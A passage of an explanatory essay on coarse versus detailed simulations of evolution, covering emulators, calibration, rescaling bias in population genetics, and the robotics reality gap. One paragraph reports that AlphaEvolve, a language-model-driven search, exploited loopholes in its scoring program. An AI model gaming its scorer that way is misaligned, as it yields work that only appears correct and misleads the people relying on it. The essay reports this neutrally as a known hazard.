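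The number of detailed runs needed also grows when the task is harder than predicting a smooth curve. *Simulation-Efficient Cosmological Inference with Multi-Fidelity SBI* (2025) describes neural networks that infer the settings that produced a power spectrum. They used 10,000 coarse runs and between 100 and 1,000 detailed ones, plus another 2,000 detailed runs for testing. *Field-level weak lensing cosmology with 60 simulations using multifidelity simulation-based inference* (2026) reduces the number of detailed runs for a related task to 60 by training networks on coarse simulations first and then adjusting them with detailed ones. The two kinds of run don't have to share settings or starting conditions. *Dark Quest II* (2026) treats resolution as one more setting, so that a single network can use coarse and detailed runs together.

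A more flexible emulator is sometimes less accurate. In *Bayesian Emulation of Multi-fidelity Earth System Modelling Using Hierarchical Gaussian Processes*, Xiong, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of emulator on a tsunami simulator and a land-surface model. The most flexible, a "deep" Gaussian process, was the most accurate for the land surface, where it had 30 detailed runs. With only 10 detailed tsunami runs, it did worse than an emulator that used no coarse runs at all.

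### Why evolution is harder to emulate

Cosmologists have three advantages that a researcher simulating evolution would mostly lack.

The results of cosmological simulations change smoothly, so a little more matter in the universe makes it a little clumpier. But in the running example, a small increase in predation can switch the outcome from survival to extinction. Each female has 40 young, so the population grows by a fifth every generation if 6% survive and shrinks by a fifth if 4% do. At 4%, a population of 5,000 females would almost certainly be extinct within 50 generations. A Gaussian process fitted to a few settings on either side of the switch would predict a gentle slope in between.

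Cosmologists also know how their coarse simulations go wrong. The coarse and detailed versions apply the same law of gravity, and the coarse one becomes unreliable at distances close to the spacing between its particles. Ho and colleagues made no predictions at scales finer than the coarse runs could resolve. A coarse simulation of evolution that uses a table of survival rates leaves out hunger, fear and learning, and nobody can calculate in advance where those omissions will matter.

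Finally, chance plays little part in Ho and colleagues' simulations. They gave every simulation the same random starting pattern and changed only the settings, so they needed only one detailed run at each setting. But if a trait evolves in 1% of histories, estimating its frequency to within half a percentage point takes about 400 detailed histories at each setting, as calculated earlier. Three settings would take 1,200 histories and 240 billion lives.

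Emulators should therefore work best for questions about individual animals, such as how foraging success depends on temperature. For these questions, the response is probably smooth, and ten lives at each setting give a usable average. The researcher could then use the emulator's predictions as inputs to coarse histories.

Even for these questions, an emulator lacks the guarantee that the corrected average gets from randomly chosen pairs. Suppose a predator in the detailed simulation hunts only between 18 and 22 degrees and reduces foraging success at 20 degrees to 0.18. The runs at 5, 15 and 25 degrees would not reveal this. Simulating thousands more animals at those three temperatures would narrow the emulator's band at 20 degrees from 0.24–0.30 to 0.25–0.28, but the true value would still lie far outside it. A researcher who needs only the average over all temperatures can avoid this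 problem by using the emulator as the coarse model and correcting it with new detailed lives at randomly chosen temperatures.

### When fitted parameters absorb the model's errors

So far the coarse model has been fixed, but a coarse model usually has parameters of its own that the researcher can adjust, such as how much food an animal finds per hour. Calibration means choosing these values so that the model matches observations. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a method that allows for errors in the model as well as uncertainty about its parameters. In the notation above, it assumes that

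observation = model(*x*, θ) + discrepancy(*x*) + measurement error,

where θ stands for the unknown parameters. Kennedy and O'Hagan illustrated it with data from a release of radiation at Tomsk in Russia. In a simulation of evolution, the observations would be the results of detailed runs, and the model would be the coarse one.

If the researcher leaves out the discrepancy, the parameters shift to make up for whatever the model lacks. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, studied this with an imaginary machine that turns effort into work. The model is

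work = β × effort,

and the true value of β is 0.65. But friction wastes more of the effort as the machine works harder, so the work it really does is

0.65 × effort / (1 + 0.05 × effort).

*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) gives estimates of β, with standard errors, from fitting the straight line to simulated measurements.

| Measurements | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
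|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.533 ± 0.023 |
| 31 | 0.656 ± 0.038 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.529 ± 0.011 |
| 91 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.528 ± 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

More measurements only increase confidence in a wrong value. In the middle column, the true value is about three standard errors from the estimate with 11 measurements and more than six with 91. The estimate also depends on where the measurements are, because a different slope fits best in each range.

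The wrong value of β causes little error within the range of the data. With β at 0.565, the line predicts 0.85 units of work at an effort of 1.5, where the machine does 0.91. The error grows outside that range. The line is 13% too high at an effort of 6, and at 20 it predicts 11.3 units when the machine does 6.5.

The same could happen with a coarse animal that finds food at a fixed rate per hour, if detailed animals tire during the day. A researcher who calibrated the rate on short winter days would set it slightly too low and still overestimate how much the animals eat on long summer days. Selection could also move the animals outside the calibrated range, for example by favouring those that forage for longer.

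O'Hagan's other example is an object that heats up in a hot liquid and then cools as the liquid does. Its true temperature peaks at 12.2, at time 2.2. A slightly wrong model fitted to 91 measurements from before time 1 predicts a peak of 19.4 at time 5.0, with a standard error of only 1.6 for the height of the peak. Detailed runs of the first part of an evolutionary history could mislead in a similar way about the rest.

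Adding a discrepancy term helps only partly. When Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan modelled the discrepancy as a Gaussian process, predictions within the range of the data became correct and improved with more measurements. But the range of plausible values for β became much wider, stopped shrinking as measurements accumulated and still missed 0.65. Even unlimited measurements can determine only the sum of the model's prediction and the discrepancy, so any value of β can fit the data perfectly with a suitable discrepancy. If β is 0.5, for instance, the discrepancy is the machine's output minus half the effort.

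The coarse emulator can absorb errors too. *Calibration and Sensitivity*, a textbook chapter, warns that if the emulator, the parameters and the discrepancy are all fitted at once, the observations can pull the emulator away from the runs it should reproduce. The chapter recommends fitting the emulator to the coarse runs alone, then estimating the parameters and the discrepancy.

### Testing with fresh detailed runs

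The most direct way to check an emulator is to run the detailed simulation at new settings and compare the results with the emulator's predictions. This can take more detailed runs than the fitting did. The cosmologists who fitted their emulators to 3 detailed runs, for example, tested them on 10 more.

A test that small can detect only common failures. If the emulator does well at ten settings picked at random, it could still fail at up to 26% of settings (with 95% confidence). After three successful tests the figure is 63%, and getting it down to 3% takes about 100. The tests also apply only to the range they came from, so a researcher who saw good results at efforts up to 4 would not have learned how badly the straight line does at 20.

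To simulate fewer detailed lives, the researcher can leave out one detailed setting at a time, refit the emulator to the others and predict the missing result. Every run then serves for both fitting and testing. With three detailed runs, however, there are only three tests, each of an emulator fitted to just two runs. Yang and colleagues calculated that about 7 detailed runs would be most efficient for their wide range of settings, but they ran 21, partly to make this kind of test more reliable.

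### Using knowledge about the discrepancy

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true value of β only when they added realistic assumptions about the discrepancy. They assumed that it is zero at zero effort, starts out flat, and then becomes increasingly negative. These assumptions follow from knowing that friction wastes little at low effort and more at high effort. Somebody who knows that animals get tired in the detailed simulation but not in the coarse one could make the same assumptions about food and hours of foraging.

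Predicting beyond the data requires knowing how the discrepancy behaves there too, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging". A standard Gaussian process is a poor substitute for this knowledge because its prediction far from the data returns to its starting assumption, usually zero. In the temperature example, the difference between detailed and coarse results went from −0.02 at 5 degrees to −0.08 at 25 degrees, but the prediction for 35 degrees is only −0.047. The band there is wide (±0.076), but the method does not account for the trend.

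The documentation for the mogp-emulator software package recommends relying on an expert's judgement of the discrepancy when there are few observations. But a civilization simulating animals that have never existed might have no such expert.

Experiments on the coarse model can provide some of the knowledge. Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming (2025), in *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models*, recommend changing a simulator's simplifications to see how much the results move. A researcher could let the risk from predators vary with hunger, add random noise to each day's weight gain, or replace a constant birth rate with one that drifts. If such changes move foraging success by 0.03, the researcher has reason to expect errors of at least about that size. These experiments require no detailed lives, but they can't measure the effect of anything the researcher didn't think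 to vary or couldn't add to the coarse program. Goldstein and colleagues call this remaining error external discrepancy, and researchers have to estimate it using judgement or by comparing the model with the system itself.

### Ruling out values instead of choosing the best

Calibration looks for the best parameter values. Goldstein and colleagues describe an alternative, history matching, which keeps every value that matches the observations acceptably well, given all the known uncertainties. A common rule is to discard a value if the resulting prediction is more than three standard deviations from an observation, where the standard deviation includes an allowance for errors in the model.

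Suppose somebody measures the machine's work without error at efforts of 2 and 4 and gets 1.18 and 2.17 units. Which values of β this rules out depends on the allowance for the model's error, given here as a percentage of the measured work.

| Allowance (one standard deviation) | Surviving values of β |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 2% | 0.56 to 0.57 |
| 10% | 0.41 to 0.70 |

With an allowance of 1%, no value fits both measurements, which shows that the model is worse than the researcher assumed. Ordinary fitting would still have returned a best value. An allowance of 2% is more dangerous because it leaves a narrow range that looks precise but excludes the true value of 0.65. An allowance of 10% keeps the true value, along with many others.

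The researcher can then run coarse histories with a selection of the surviving values and report the range of outcomes. This requires more coarse runs but no additional detailed ones. If all the surviving values lead to the same conclusion, the researcher doesn't need to know which is right. But the range can still be wrong outside the tested conditions, because every surviving version of the model lacks the same process. For example, at an effort of 20, the model predicts between 8.3 and 14.1 units of work for values of β between 0.41 and 0.70, but the machine does 6.5.

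## Hidden bias in scaled-down population simulations, and how many detailed runs reveal it

When a population is too large to simulate, population geneticists simulate a smaller one, adjust the other settings to compensate, and convert the results back. They have relied on this coarse model for decades, but few of them checked the conversion closely until recently, and some of the results are far off. The simulated organisms are only strings of genetic data, so researchers could run a thousand full-size simulations without any risk of suffering and measure each error precisely. They could then work out how few full-size runs would have been enough to detect it.

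### How rescaling works

To rescale a simulation, the researcher divides the population size by a factor *Q*, multiplies the mutation rate, the recombination rate and the strength of selection by *Q*, and simulates 1/*Q* as many generations. (Recombination is the mixing of an animal's two copies of a chromosome before it passes one on.) If something takes 30 generations in the small population, the researcher reports 30 × *Q* generations.

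*The rights and wrongs of rescaling in population genetics simulations* (Johri, Pouyet and Charlesworth, 2026) traces the justification for rescaling to the geneticist Alan Robertson, who explained it in 1960 using diffusion theory. This theory treats the frequency of a gene variant in a population as a quantity that changes smoothly under selection and chance. The course of evolution then depends on the population size times the strength of selection, and the population size alone affects only how long evolution takes.

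Suppose a population of 10,000 animals carries 20,000 copies of a gene, two per animal, and half are of a type that leaves 1% more copies than the alternative. Over ten generations, selection raises that type's share by about 2.5 percentage points, and chance moves it up or down by about 1.1 points. Rescaling by 10 gives a population of 1,000 animals and an advantage of 10%. In one generation, selection then raises the share by 2.4 points and chance moves it by 1.1. One generation of the small population therefore has almost the same effect as ten generations of the large one.

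The scaled-down simulation matches the full population less closely as *Q* grows. At *Q* = 100, the advantage is 100%, and selection raises the share by 17 points in one generation, compared with 23 points over a hundred generations in the full population.

Rescaling greatly reduces the number of simulated lives because it cuts both the population size and the number of generations. The evolutionary history in the earlier example had 5,000 breeding females, 1,000 generations and 200 million lives. Rescaled by 20, it would have 250 females, 50 generations and 500,000 lives. If those lives were simulated in full detail and were no worse than the originals, the suffering ratio *r* would be 1/400. They might well be worse, since each harmful mutation would have 20 times the effect.

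Rescaling is common. Hill and Robertson used it in the 1960s when they compared populations of 16 and 8, according to *Population size rescaling significantly biases outcomes of forward-in-time population genetic simulations* (Dabi and Schrider, 2024). The software described in *A community-maintained standard library of population genetic models* offers it as a single setting, with a warning about "subtle differences, especially in the presence of selection". More recently, *Ancient inversion polymorphisms associate with sexually selected traits across natural guppy populations* used "a standard rescaling factor" to test how long a variant with no effect on fitness would persist by chance.

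### What the full-size runs showed

Dabi and Schrider compared full-size and rescaled populations in SLiM, a widely used program that simulates every individual. Most of their full-size populations had 10,000 members with a genome of 25 million DNA letters, and they rescaled them by factors of 2, 5, 10 and 20. They usually ran 1,000 simulations at each setting. At higher factors, some runs crashed with an error message that the population had reached infinite fitness.

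The outcomes they measured included the share of new mutations that became fixed (eventually carried by every member of the population) and how long fixation took. The table gives the error in the rescaled average after conversion, so +100% would mean a result twice as high as in the full-size runs.

| Outcome | *Q* = 2 | *Q* = 5 | *Q* = 10 | *Q* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful mutations fixed, no beneficial mutations | +4% | +23% | +63% | +141% |
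| The same, with harmful mutations much rarer | −0.3% | +4% | +12% | +37% |
| The same as the first row, but with beneficial mutations added | −0.2% | −0.5% | −0.6% | −0.1% |
| Share of beneficial mutations fixed | −6% | −24% | −48% | −73% |
| Time for a neutral mutation to become fixed, no beneficial mutations | −4% | −19% | −49% | −85% |
| The same, with beneficial mutations added | +1% | +2% | +2% | −3% |

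The first and third rows differ only in whether beneficial mutations can occur. A researcher who tested only the version with beneficial mutations, and compared the share of harmful mutations that became fixed, would have concluded that rescaling by 20 was safe. Without beneficial mutations, the same rescaling gives more than twice the true share.

In the last row, neutral mutations took an average of 622 generations to become fixed in the full-size population, and 628, 636, 634 and 601 generations as *Q* rose from 2 to 20. The error grows, shrinks and then changes sign, so you can't predict the error at *Q* = 20 from the errors at lower *Q*.

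Extrapolating from several coarse models to the detailed one would avoid detailed runs altogether, but in this case it makes the estimate worse. A straight line through the results at *Q* = 20, 10 and 5 predicts 650 generations for the full-size population, which is twice as far from the true 622 as the result at *Q* = 5. The results at 5 and 10 are both about 2% too high, but they differ by only two generations, which could persuade a researcher that the choice of factor hardly matters.

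Correcting the average of one outcome does not correct the rest of the simulation. In the version with beneficial mutations, the average fixation time matched the full-size runs better at *Q* = 10 than at *Q* = 5, but the spread of fixation times matched them less well. Dabi and Schrider therefore doubt that shifting the rescaled results by a fixed amount would correct them. The correction from paired runs only has to be right for the average of the quantity of interest. A researcher interested in several quantities needs a separate correction for each, though the same pairs can provide them all.

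### Where the theory breaks down

Diffusion theory assumes that selection changes the population only slightly in each generation. Dabi and Schrider gave beneficial mutations a selection coefficient of 0.05, so two copies give an animal 5% more offspring and one copy gives it 2.5% more. A new mutation starts as a single copy, and its 2.5% advantage gives it about a 4.8% chance of escaping early extinction. Rescaling by 20 raises the advantage to 50%. The converted result would be correct if the chance also rose 20-fold, to 97%, but it rises only to 58%, so the result is 40% too low. The shortfall in the simulations was 73%, probably in part because the mutations also interfered with one another's spread.

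Harmful mutations face a stricter limit because their selection coefficients can't go below −1, the value at which an animal leaves no offspring. Johri and colleagues give the example of a mutation with a coefficient of −0.1, which reduces the number of offspring by a tenth. Rescaling by a factor of 10 already brings the coefficient to −1, and a factor of 100 makes it −10, which is meaningless. Based on the wide distribution of harmful mutation strengths in Dabi and Schrider's simulations, about one in six of these mutations would have a coefficient below −1 at *Q* = 20, compared with fewer than one in 10,000 without rescaling.

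Recombination has a limit too. Two genes on different chromosomes separate half of the time, and no two genes normally separate more often than that, so the researcher can't multiply this rate by anything. For genes on the same chromosome, the usual formula for the recombination rate is

½ × (1 − e^(−2*d*)),

where *d* is the average number of crossovers between them. If *d* is 0.01, multiplying it by 100 raises the recombination rate only 44-fold. If *d* is 0.1, the rate rises less than sixfold. Selection is then 100 times as strong, but genes are not separated 100 times as often, so harmful mutations drag more of their neighbours down with them.

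Geneticists call this loss of neighbouring variation background selection. Johri and colleagues simulated it in a million-letter stretch of DNA in a population resembling fruit flies. In theory, selection should have left 74% of the variation at neutral sites. Scaling down by factors of 100 and 200 gave about the right result, but factors of 500 and 1,000 removed substantially too much variation. Ferrari and colleagues (2025) warn of the same effect in their title, *Parameter scaling in population genetics simulations may introduce unintended background selection*. Dabi and Schrider had already cited a 2024 preprint by the same group as support for their own finding that rescaling alters results.

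The remedy is to simulate shorter pieces of DNA as the scaling factor rises. Johri and colleagues estimate that, for fruit flies, a simulated region can contain about 500 genes at a factor of 20 but only about 11 at a factor of 1,000. They call this rule conservative because some of their simulations of longer regions also gave good results.

Johri and colleagues defend rescaling within these limits. They show that it preserves several quantities, such as the time a mutation takes to become fixed and the pattern of common and rare variants in a small sample. Other quantities change by a known factor. For example, the reduction in average fitness due to harmful mutations is *Q* times too large, so the researcher can divide it by *Q*. They also cite Marsh, Kaushik and Johri (2026), who found that even large rescaling factors didn't distort the variation around a single beneficial mutation as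 it spread, but that rescaling did cause errors across longer stretches of DNA.

For some quantities, no conversion factor works. In a population of 10,000, a new neutral mutation that eventually disappears lasts about 18 generations on average. In a population of 500, it lasts about 12, but the usual conversion would turn that into 236.

Uricchio and Hernandez (2014), in *Robust forward simulations of recurrent hitchhiking*, used theory to choose the scaling factor in advance. They studied how a series of beneficial mutations reduces variation in the DNA around them. Simple rescaling gave nearly the right amount of variation when selection was weak, but not when it was strong. They derived a formula for the error and used it to find the smallest population that would keep the error below a chosen limit. The method assumes that one beneficial mutation rarely appears while another is still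 spreading, and they advise caution if the chance of such an overlap is above about 5%. They calculated a chance of about 1% for one published estimate of selection in fruit flies and about 21% for another, and the method failed with the second estimate.

All of these studies used simple populations with random mating and a size that doesn't depend on how well the animals do. Dabi and Schrider note that there is no standard way to rescale simulations with movement through space or several interacting species. A world with hawks, hungry animals and patches of food would have both, so someone who halved the number of animals would also have to decide how to treat the hawks.

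### When ten runs were enough

Dabi and Schrider also tested how many runs a researcher would need to measure these errors. They drew random subsets of 100 or 10 runs from their full set, recalculated the errors, and repeated this 1,000 times.

In the two versions they tested with the 25-million-letter genome, one with beneficial mutations and one without, 100 runs gave nearly the same answers as 1,000. Even 10 runs usually gave a similar estimate of the error in the average, though it varied more between subsets. Errors in the shape of a distribution were harder to measure with so few runs.

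These runs weren't paired, but small samples were enough because each run already averages over a huge number of events. By their settings, a single full-size run contains about 240 million new mutations, including roughly 3,000 neutral and 18,000 beneficial ones that become fixed, so most of the random variation cancels out within the run. Even at *Q* = 2, a program trained on 80% of the runs could tell rescaled runs from full-size ones with 100% accuracy, using only the shares of mutations fixed. The largest error in those shares was 6%. Two bell curves with equal spread are that easy to separate only if their averages are more than four standard deviations apart.

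Using a small number of runs worked much less well in a model of fruit flies with strong selection. The real population was too large to simulate in full, so Dabi and Schrider simulated a stretch of only 10,000 DNA letters, and a typical sample from a run contained fewer than 20 mutations. With 100 runs, they could recover some of the errors, such as the error in time to fixation for beneficial mutations, but their estimates of most others shifted substantially. With 10 runs, they recovered even fewer.

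Dabi and Schrider couldn't run this model at full size, even for the short stretch, so they used *Q* = 20 as the reference and compared it with factors of 50 to 200. At *Q* = 200, neutral mutations took 66% longer to become fixed than in the reference runs. But selection in the reference was already 20 times too strong, so nobody knows how far either result is from the full-size population. Similarly, someone who checked a coarse model of animals against one kept only moderately detailed, to avoid creating sentient beings, would measure only the difference between the two models.

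Dabi and Schrider suggest running a few full-size simulations to choose an acceptable scaling factor before starting a large project. *Deleterious variation shapes the genomic landscape of introgression* reports such a test for interbreeding populations, comparing factors of 2, 5 and 10 with an unscaled simulation. The researchers chose 5 for most of their work.

### How many pairs it takes to detect a bias

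The number of runs needed depends on the size of the bias relative to the spread between runs. Let *b* be the bias and σ the standard deviation of both the detailed and the coarse results. To have an 80% chance of detecting the bias with the usual 5% significance test, the researcher needs about

*n* = 7.85 × 2(1 − ρ)σ² / *b*²

pairs. The factor 2(1 − ρ)σ² is the variance of the difference within a pair. The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the 5% chance of a false alarm and 0.84 sets the 80% chance of a detection.

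| Bias, in standard deviations | Pairs at ρ = 0.5 | Pairs at ρ = 0.8 | Pairs at ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 197 | 79 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 785 | 314 | 79 |
| 0.05 | 3,140 | 1,256 | 314 |

In the foraging example, σ was 0.16 and the correlation was 0.95, so detecting a bias of 0.016 would take about 79 pairs. With ten pairs, the chance of detecting it is only about 15%. If the bias is 0.04, as the ten pairs in that example suggested, the chance of detecting it with ten pairs is about 60%. A researcher who finds no significant difference after ten pairs has therefore learned fairly little. If the average difference were −0.01, the 95% interval would run from about −0.05 to +0.03.

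If the researcher checks twenty different outcomes with the same pairs, one false alarm is likely even when the coarse model has no bias. A stricter test to prevent this requires about 150 pairs instead of 79.

A researcher who always adds the correction doesn't need to detect the bias first. The corrected estimate is unbiased whether or not the correction is statistically significant, and its standard error already reflects the small number of pairs. Applying the correction only when it is significant would be a mistake. With ten pairs, an average difference has to be at least 0.036 to pass the test, so a true bias of 0.016 would go uncorrected most of the time, and when the difference did pass, the correction would be more than twice the true bias. Detection matters mainly when a researcher wants to stop making detailed runs and rely on the coarse model alone.

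Errors are much harder to detect when the question is about whole evolutionary histories than they were for the questions Dabi and Schrider asked. A history contains millions of lives but gives only one yes-or-no answer to whether tool use evolves. Suppose tool use evolves in 1% of detailed histories and 2% of coarse ones. Without pairing, an 80% chance of detecting this twofold error would require about 1,300 detailed histories, or 260 billion lives at 200 million per history. In the population-genetic simulations, a handful of runs would have been enough to detect an error of 6%.

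### Failures that small samples miss

The bias discussed so far affects most pairs to some degree, but a coarse model may instead be nearly always right and occasionally badly wrong. As with the tests of emulators, ten lives without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, because at that rate there is still a 5% chance that ten random lives include no failures.

| True failure rate | Chance that ten lives include no failure | Lives needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
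|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

Measuring how common failures are takes many more simulated lives than seeing one failure. To estimate a failure rate of 1% with a standard error of a tenth of that rate, the researcher needs about 100 failures, and so about 10,000 lives.

Dabi and Schrider met this problem in a second fruit fly model, with weak selection. Only about 3 in a trillion harmful mutations became fixed in the reference runs. At scaling factors of 50, 100 and 200, none became fixed in any run, so there was no fixation time to measure, yet their summary of results gives the error as zero. At a factor of 150, a few harmful mutations became fixed and the estimated error in their fixation time was 17%, but the estimate was so uncertain that Dabi and Schrider attribute the error to sparse data.

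How much a rare failure matters depends on how large the error can be. A failure in 1% of lives can change average foraging success by at most 0.01, but numbers of descendants have no such limit. Suppose the researcher wants to know how many breeding females descend from one female, through females only, after ten generations. The coarse model gives an average of one. In the detailed simulation, one lineage in a thousand learns to eat a new food and ends up with 200 more breeding females than its coarse partner, while all other pairs agree exactly. The true correction is then 200/1,000, or 0.2, so the coarse average is a sixth too low.

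A researcher who simulates 50 lineages in detail, with about 20,000 lives, has a 95% chance of missing the new food. The estimated correction and its standard error are then both zero, because all 50 differences are the same. If one of the 50 lineages does find the food, the estimated correction is 4, which is twenty times too high. Its standard error is also about 4, so the result would not be statistically significant. The estimate is unbiased over many repetitions, but no single repetition would come close to the right answer. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 16,000 lineages and at least 6.4 million detailed lives.

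Statisticians call differences like these heavy-tailed if rare, very large values dominate the average. In the worst cases the variance is infinite, and the usual rule that four times as many runs halve the error no longer holds. For example, if the share of differences larger than *x* falls in proportion to *x*^(−1.5), halving the error takes about eight times as many runs. A small sample rarely reveals this, because its spread nearly always looks finite and moderate.

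Coarse runs can give some warning of this problem. If a few lineages out of 100,000 coarse ones account for most of the descendants, the researcher should expect detailed lineages to be at least as uneven and shouldn't trust a standard error from 50 pairs. Capping the result, for instance by counting at most 20 descendants per lineage, makes the average much easier to estimate, but the capped average measures something different and leaves out most of the effect of the new food.

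A geneticist who rescales a simulation can also predict some failures by arithmetic, because a selection coefficient of −10 is impossible. There is no similar calculation for a table of survival rates that leaves out learning, and even thousands of detailed lives might not include the one animal that tries the new food.

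## When selection exploits what the coarse model gets wrong

In a simulation of evolution, selection can make the coarse model's rare errors common. If the model wrongly gives some unusual animal a large advantage, that animal leaves more offspring, and its descendants may come to dominate the population. A coarse simulation of dark matter also contains errors, but particles don't reproduce, so selection can't make those errors more common.

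The species in the earlier example has 200,000 young in each generation. On average, one of them is born with a new mutation that exploits a gap in the coarse program, such as a growth rule that lets very small animals live on almost no food. The program wrongly gives carriers 20% more breeding offspring. Ten lives picked at random at the start have a 0.005% chance of including a carrier. But about one in 50 new carriers founds a lasting lineage, so the first such lineage should appear after about 50 generations, and its descendants would be in the majority roughly 50 generations later.

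### Errors that selection makes common

Selection can also introduce a bias when the coarse model's errors average out to zero. Suppose 1,000 variants have true advantages with a standard deviation of 1%, and the coarse model misjudges each one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5%. A researcher who tested variants at random would find no bias. But the variant with the highest coarse score would typically appear to have an advantage of about 3.6%, of which 0.7 points would be error. If both quantities follow a bell curve, the expected share of error in the winner's score is

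σ_E² / (σ_T² + σ_E²),

where σ_T is the standard deviation of the true advantages and σ_E that of the errors. Here it is 20%.

Errors may also grow because the animals change. Suppose detailed animals tire while foraging, so in *h* hours a day they find 0.65*h*/(1 + 0.05*h*) units of food, the same formula as for O'Hagan's machine with friction. The coarse model leaves out tiredness and gives them 0.565 units an hour, which fits well up to 4 hours a day. Each hour of foraging burns 0.3 units.

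| Hours of foraging | Net gain in the coarse model | Net gain in the detailed model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 2.65 | 1.33 |
| 20 | 5.30 | 0.50 |

If the first animals forage for 2 to 4 hours, a check at the start will show that the coarse model's errors are less than 0.1 units. But in the coarse model animals always gain more by foraging longer, so the population evolves towards the longest foraging time the program allows, perhaps 20 hours. In the detailed model the population would settle at about 9.4 hours, and an animal that foraged for 20 hours would gain less than one that foraged for 2.

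People who use evolutionary search to solve problems often see this. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. In AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites programs and a scoring program decides which versions to keep. They observed a "cheating phenomenon". For instance, if a function had to be positive everywhere but the scoring program used a discrete approximation of that condition, the search could find solutions that exploited the approximation. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which uses the same system, warns that without a smooth, well-designed score, such searches tend to stagnate or exploit loopholes.

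### The reality gap

Evolutionary robotics is the closest tested analogue to coarse and detailed lives. Researchers evolve controllers, the programs that move a robot's motors, by trying thousands of them in simulation. They then run a few on a real robot, which is slower but by definition accurate. A controller often does much worse on the robot than in simulation, a difference roboticists call the reality gap.

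Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, measured the gap between simulation and reality with a four-legged robot whose gait depended on only two numbers and was scored by the distance walked in ten seconds. Over ten runs, the best controllers from the simulation walked an average of 1.29 metres there but only 0.41 metres on the real robot. The simulation handled slipping feet badly and was also less accurate for unstable gaits, in which a small error can decide whether the robot falls.

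Mouret and colleagues had only two numbers to vary, so they could map nearly every possible gait, using 5,500 tests on the robot and 5,500 in the simulation. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have only one. The good regions overlapped in a small area around one of the simulated peaks, where the simulated and real gaits looked much alike. Nothing in the simulation would lead an evolutionary search to that peak rather than the other three.

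Some exploits are easier to spot. *20 Years of Reality Gap* (Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis, 2017) describes simulated robots that "explode". Selection favors robots that break their own joints because this throws the body forward at high speed.

Jakobi's early remedy, proposed in 1997, was to add random noise to the unreliable parts of a simulation. A controller that depends on those parts then does well only some of the time, and selection stops favouring it. This worked for a six-legged robot, but Mouret and colleagues point out that Jakobi gave no general method for deciding what to make noisy or by how much.

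### Learning where the simulation fails

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux developed another remedy, the transferability approach. The researcher runs a few controllers on both the real robot and the simulated one and measures how much the two paths differ. A statistical model then predicts this difference for controllers that have run only in simulation. For the four-legged robot, the model's inputs were the distance the simulated robot walked, its average height and the direction it faced at the end.

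Evolution then continues in the simulation, with controllers selected on two criteria, how far they walk and how small their predicted disagreement is. Every 20 generations, the researcher tests the controller that differs most from the rest of the population on the real robot and updates the predictions. At the end, the researcher sets a maximum predicted disagreement and picks the controller that walks furthest within that limit.

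The statistical model resembles the discrepancy in an emulator, but here the researcher uses it to avoid errors instead of correcting them. Mouret and colleagues argue that avoiding them is easier. A handful of tests isn't enough to model the physics of a walking robot, but it may be enough to show that gaits with very rapid leg movements don't transfer.

The chosen controllers walked 1.19 metres in the simulation and 1.09 metres in reality, using 11 tests on the robot. Mouret and colleagues compared this method with several others:

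- evolving the controller entirely on the real robot, with 20 tests
- evolving it only in the simulation
- evolving it in the simulation and then adjusting it in ten steps on the robot
- using robot tests to fit a model that predicts the distance walked directly.

The transferability approach gave the longest real walks. Adjusting the controller on the robot helped, but the results were still much worse. The models that predicted distance did better than simulation alone but not significantly better than evolution on the robot. The team obtained similar results in an experiment in which a small wheeled robot had to navigate a T-shaped maze.

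In *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot*, Cully and Mouret (2013) tried the approach on a harder task. Their robot had six legs and 18 motors, and they wanted hundreds of controllers that would each take it to a different place. They tested one randomly chosen controller on the robot every 50 generations, or 60 tests in 3,000 generations. After about two and a half hours, a typical run had produced 375 controllers.

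Cully and Mouret divided the area around the robot into 30 regions. In all five runs, they tested the controller in each region with the best predicted agreement between simulation and reality. After three-second walks, the median distance between the simulated and real end points was 13.5 centimetres. In every run, a few controllers ended up far from where the simulation had put them, because the model had predicted their disagreement badly. Many simulated controllers for hard-to-reach places also relied on movements that the real robot couldn't make. The predictions of disagreement are themselves a coarse model, so selection can exploit their errors too.

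In a 2017 retrospective, Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis reported that none of the simulators they had tried was notably more accurate than the others, and that all had a reality gap. They doubted that any simulator would ever be both fast enough for evolution and accurate enough to cross the gap easily. But they also found that ordinary simulators were surprisingly accurate for some behaviours. With the transferability approach, the simulated and real scores of good four-legged gaits differed by less than 10%, compared with more than 100% for the best gaits from simulation alone.

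In another experiment, researchers generated thousands of gaits for an intact six-legged robot in simulation, then damaged the real robot. For every kind of damage they tried, an algorithm needed about a dozen physical tests to find a gait that worked well. The variety of gaits helped even though the simulation was badly wrong about the damaged robot.

Roboticists have made a lot of progress since then. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) report in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that modern simulators can run thousands of robots at once, and that controllers trained in simulation have beaten human champions at drone racing. They still warn that a controller can score highly by "abusing" inaccuracies in the simulation, but add that a controller can transfer to a real robot without an exact simulation if it is robust to the differences.

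### Why a method for designers misleads a biologist

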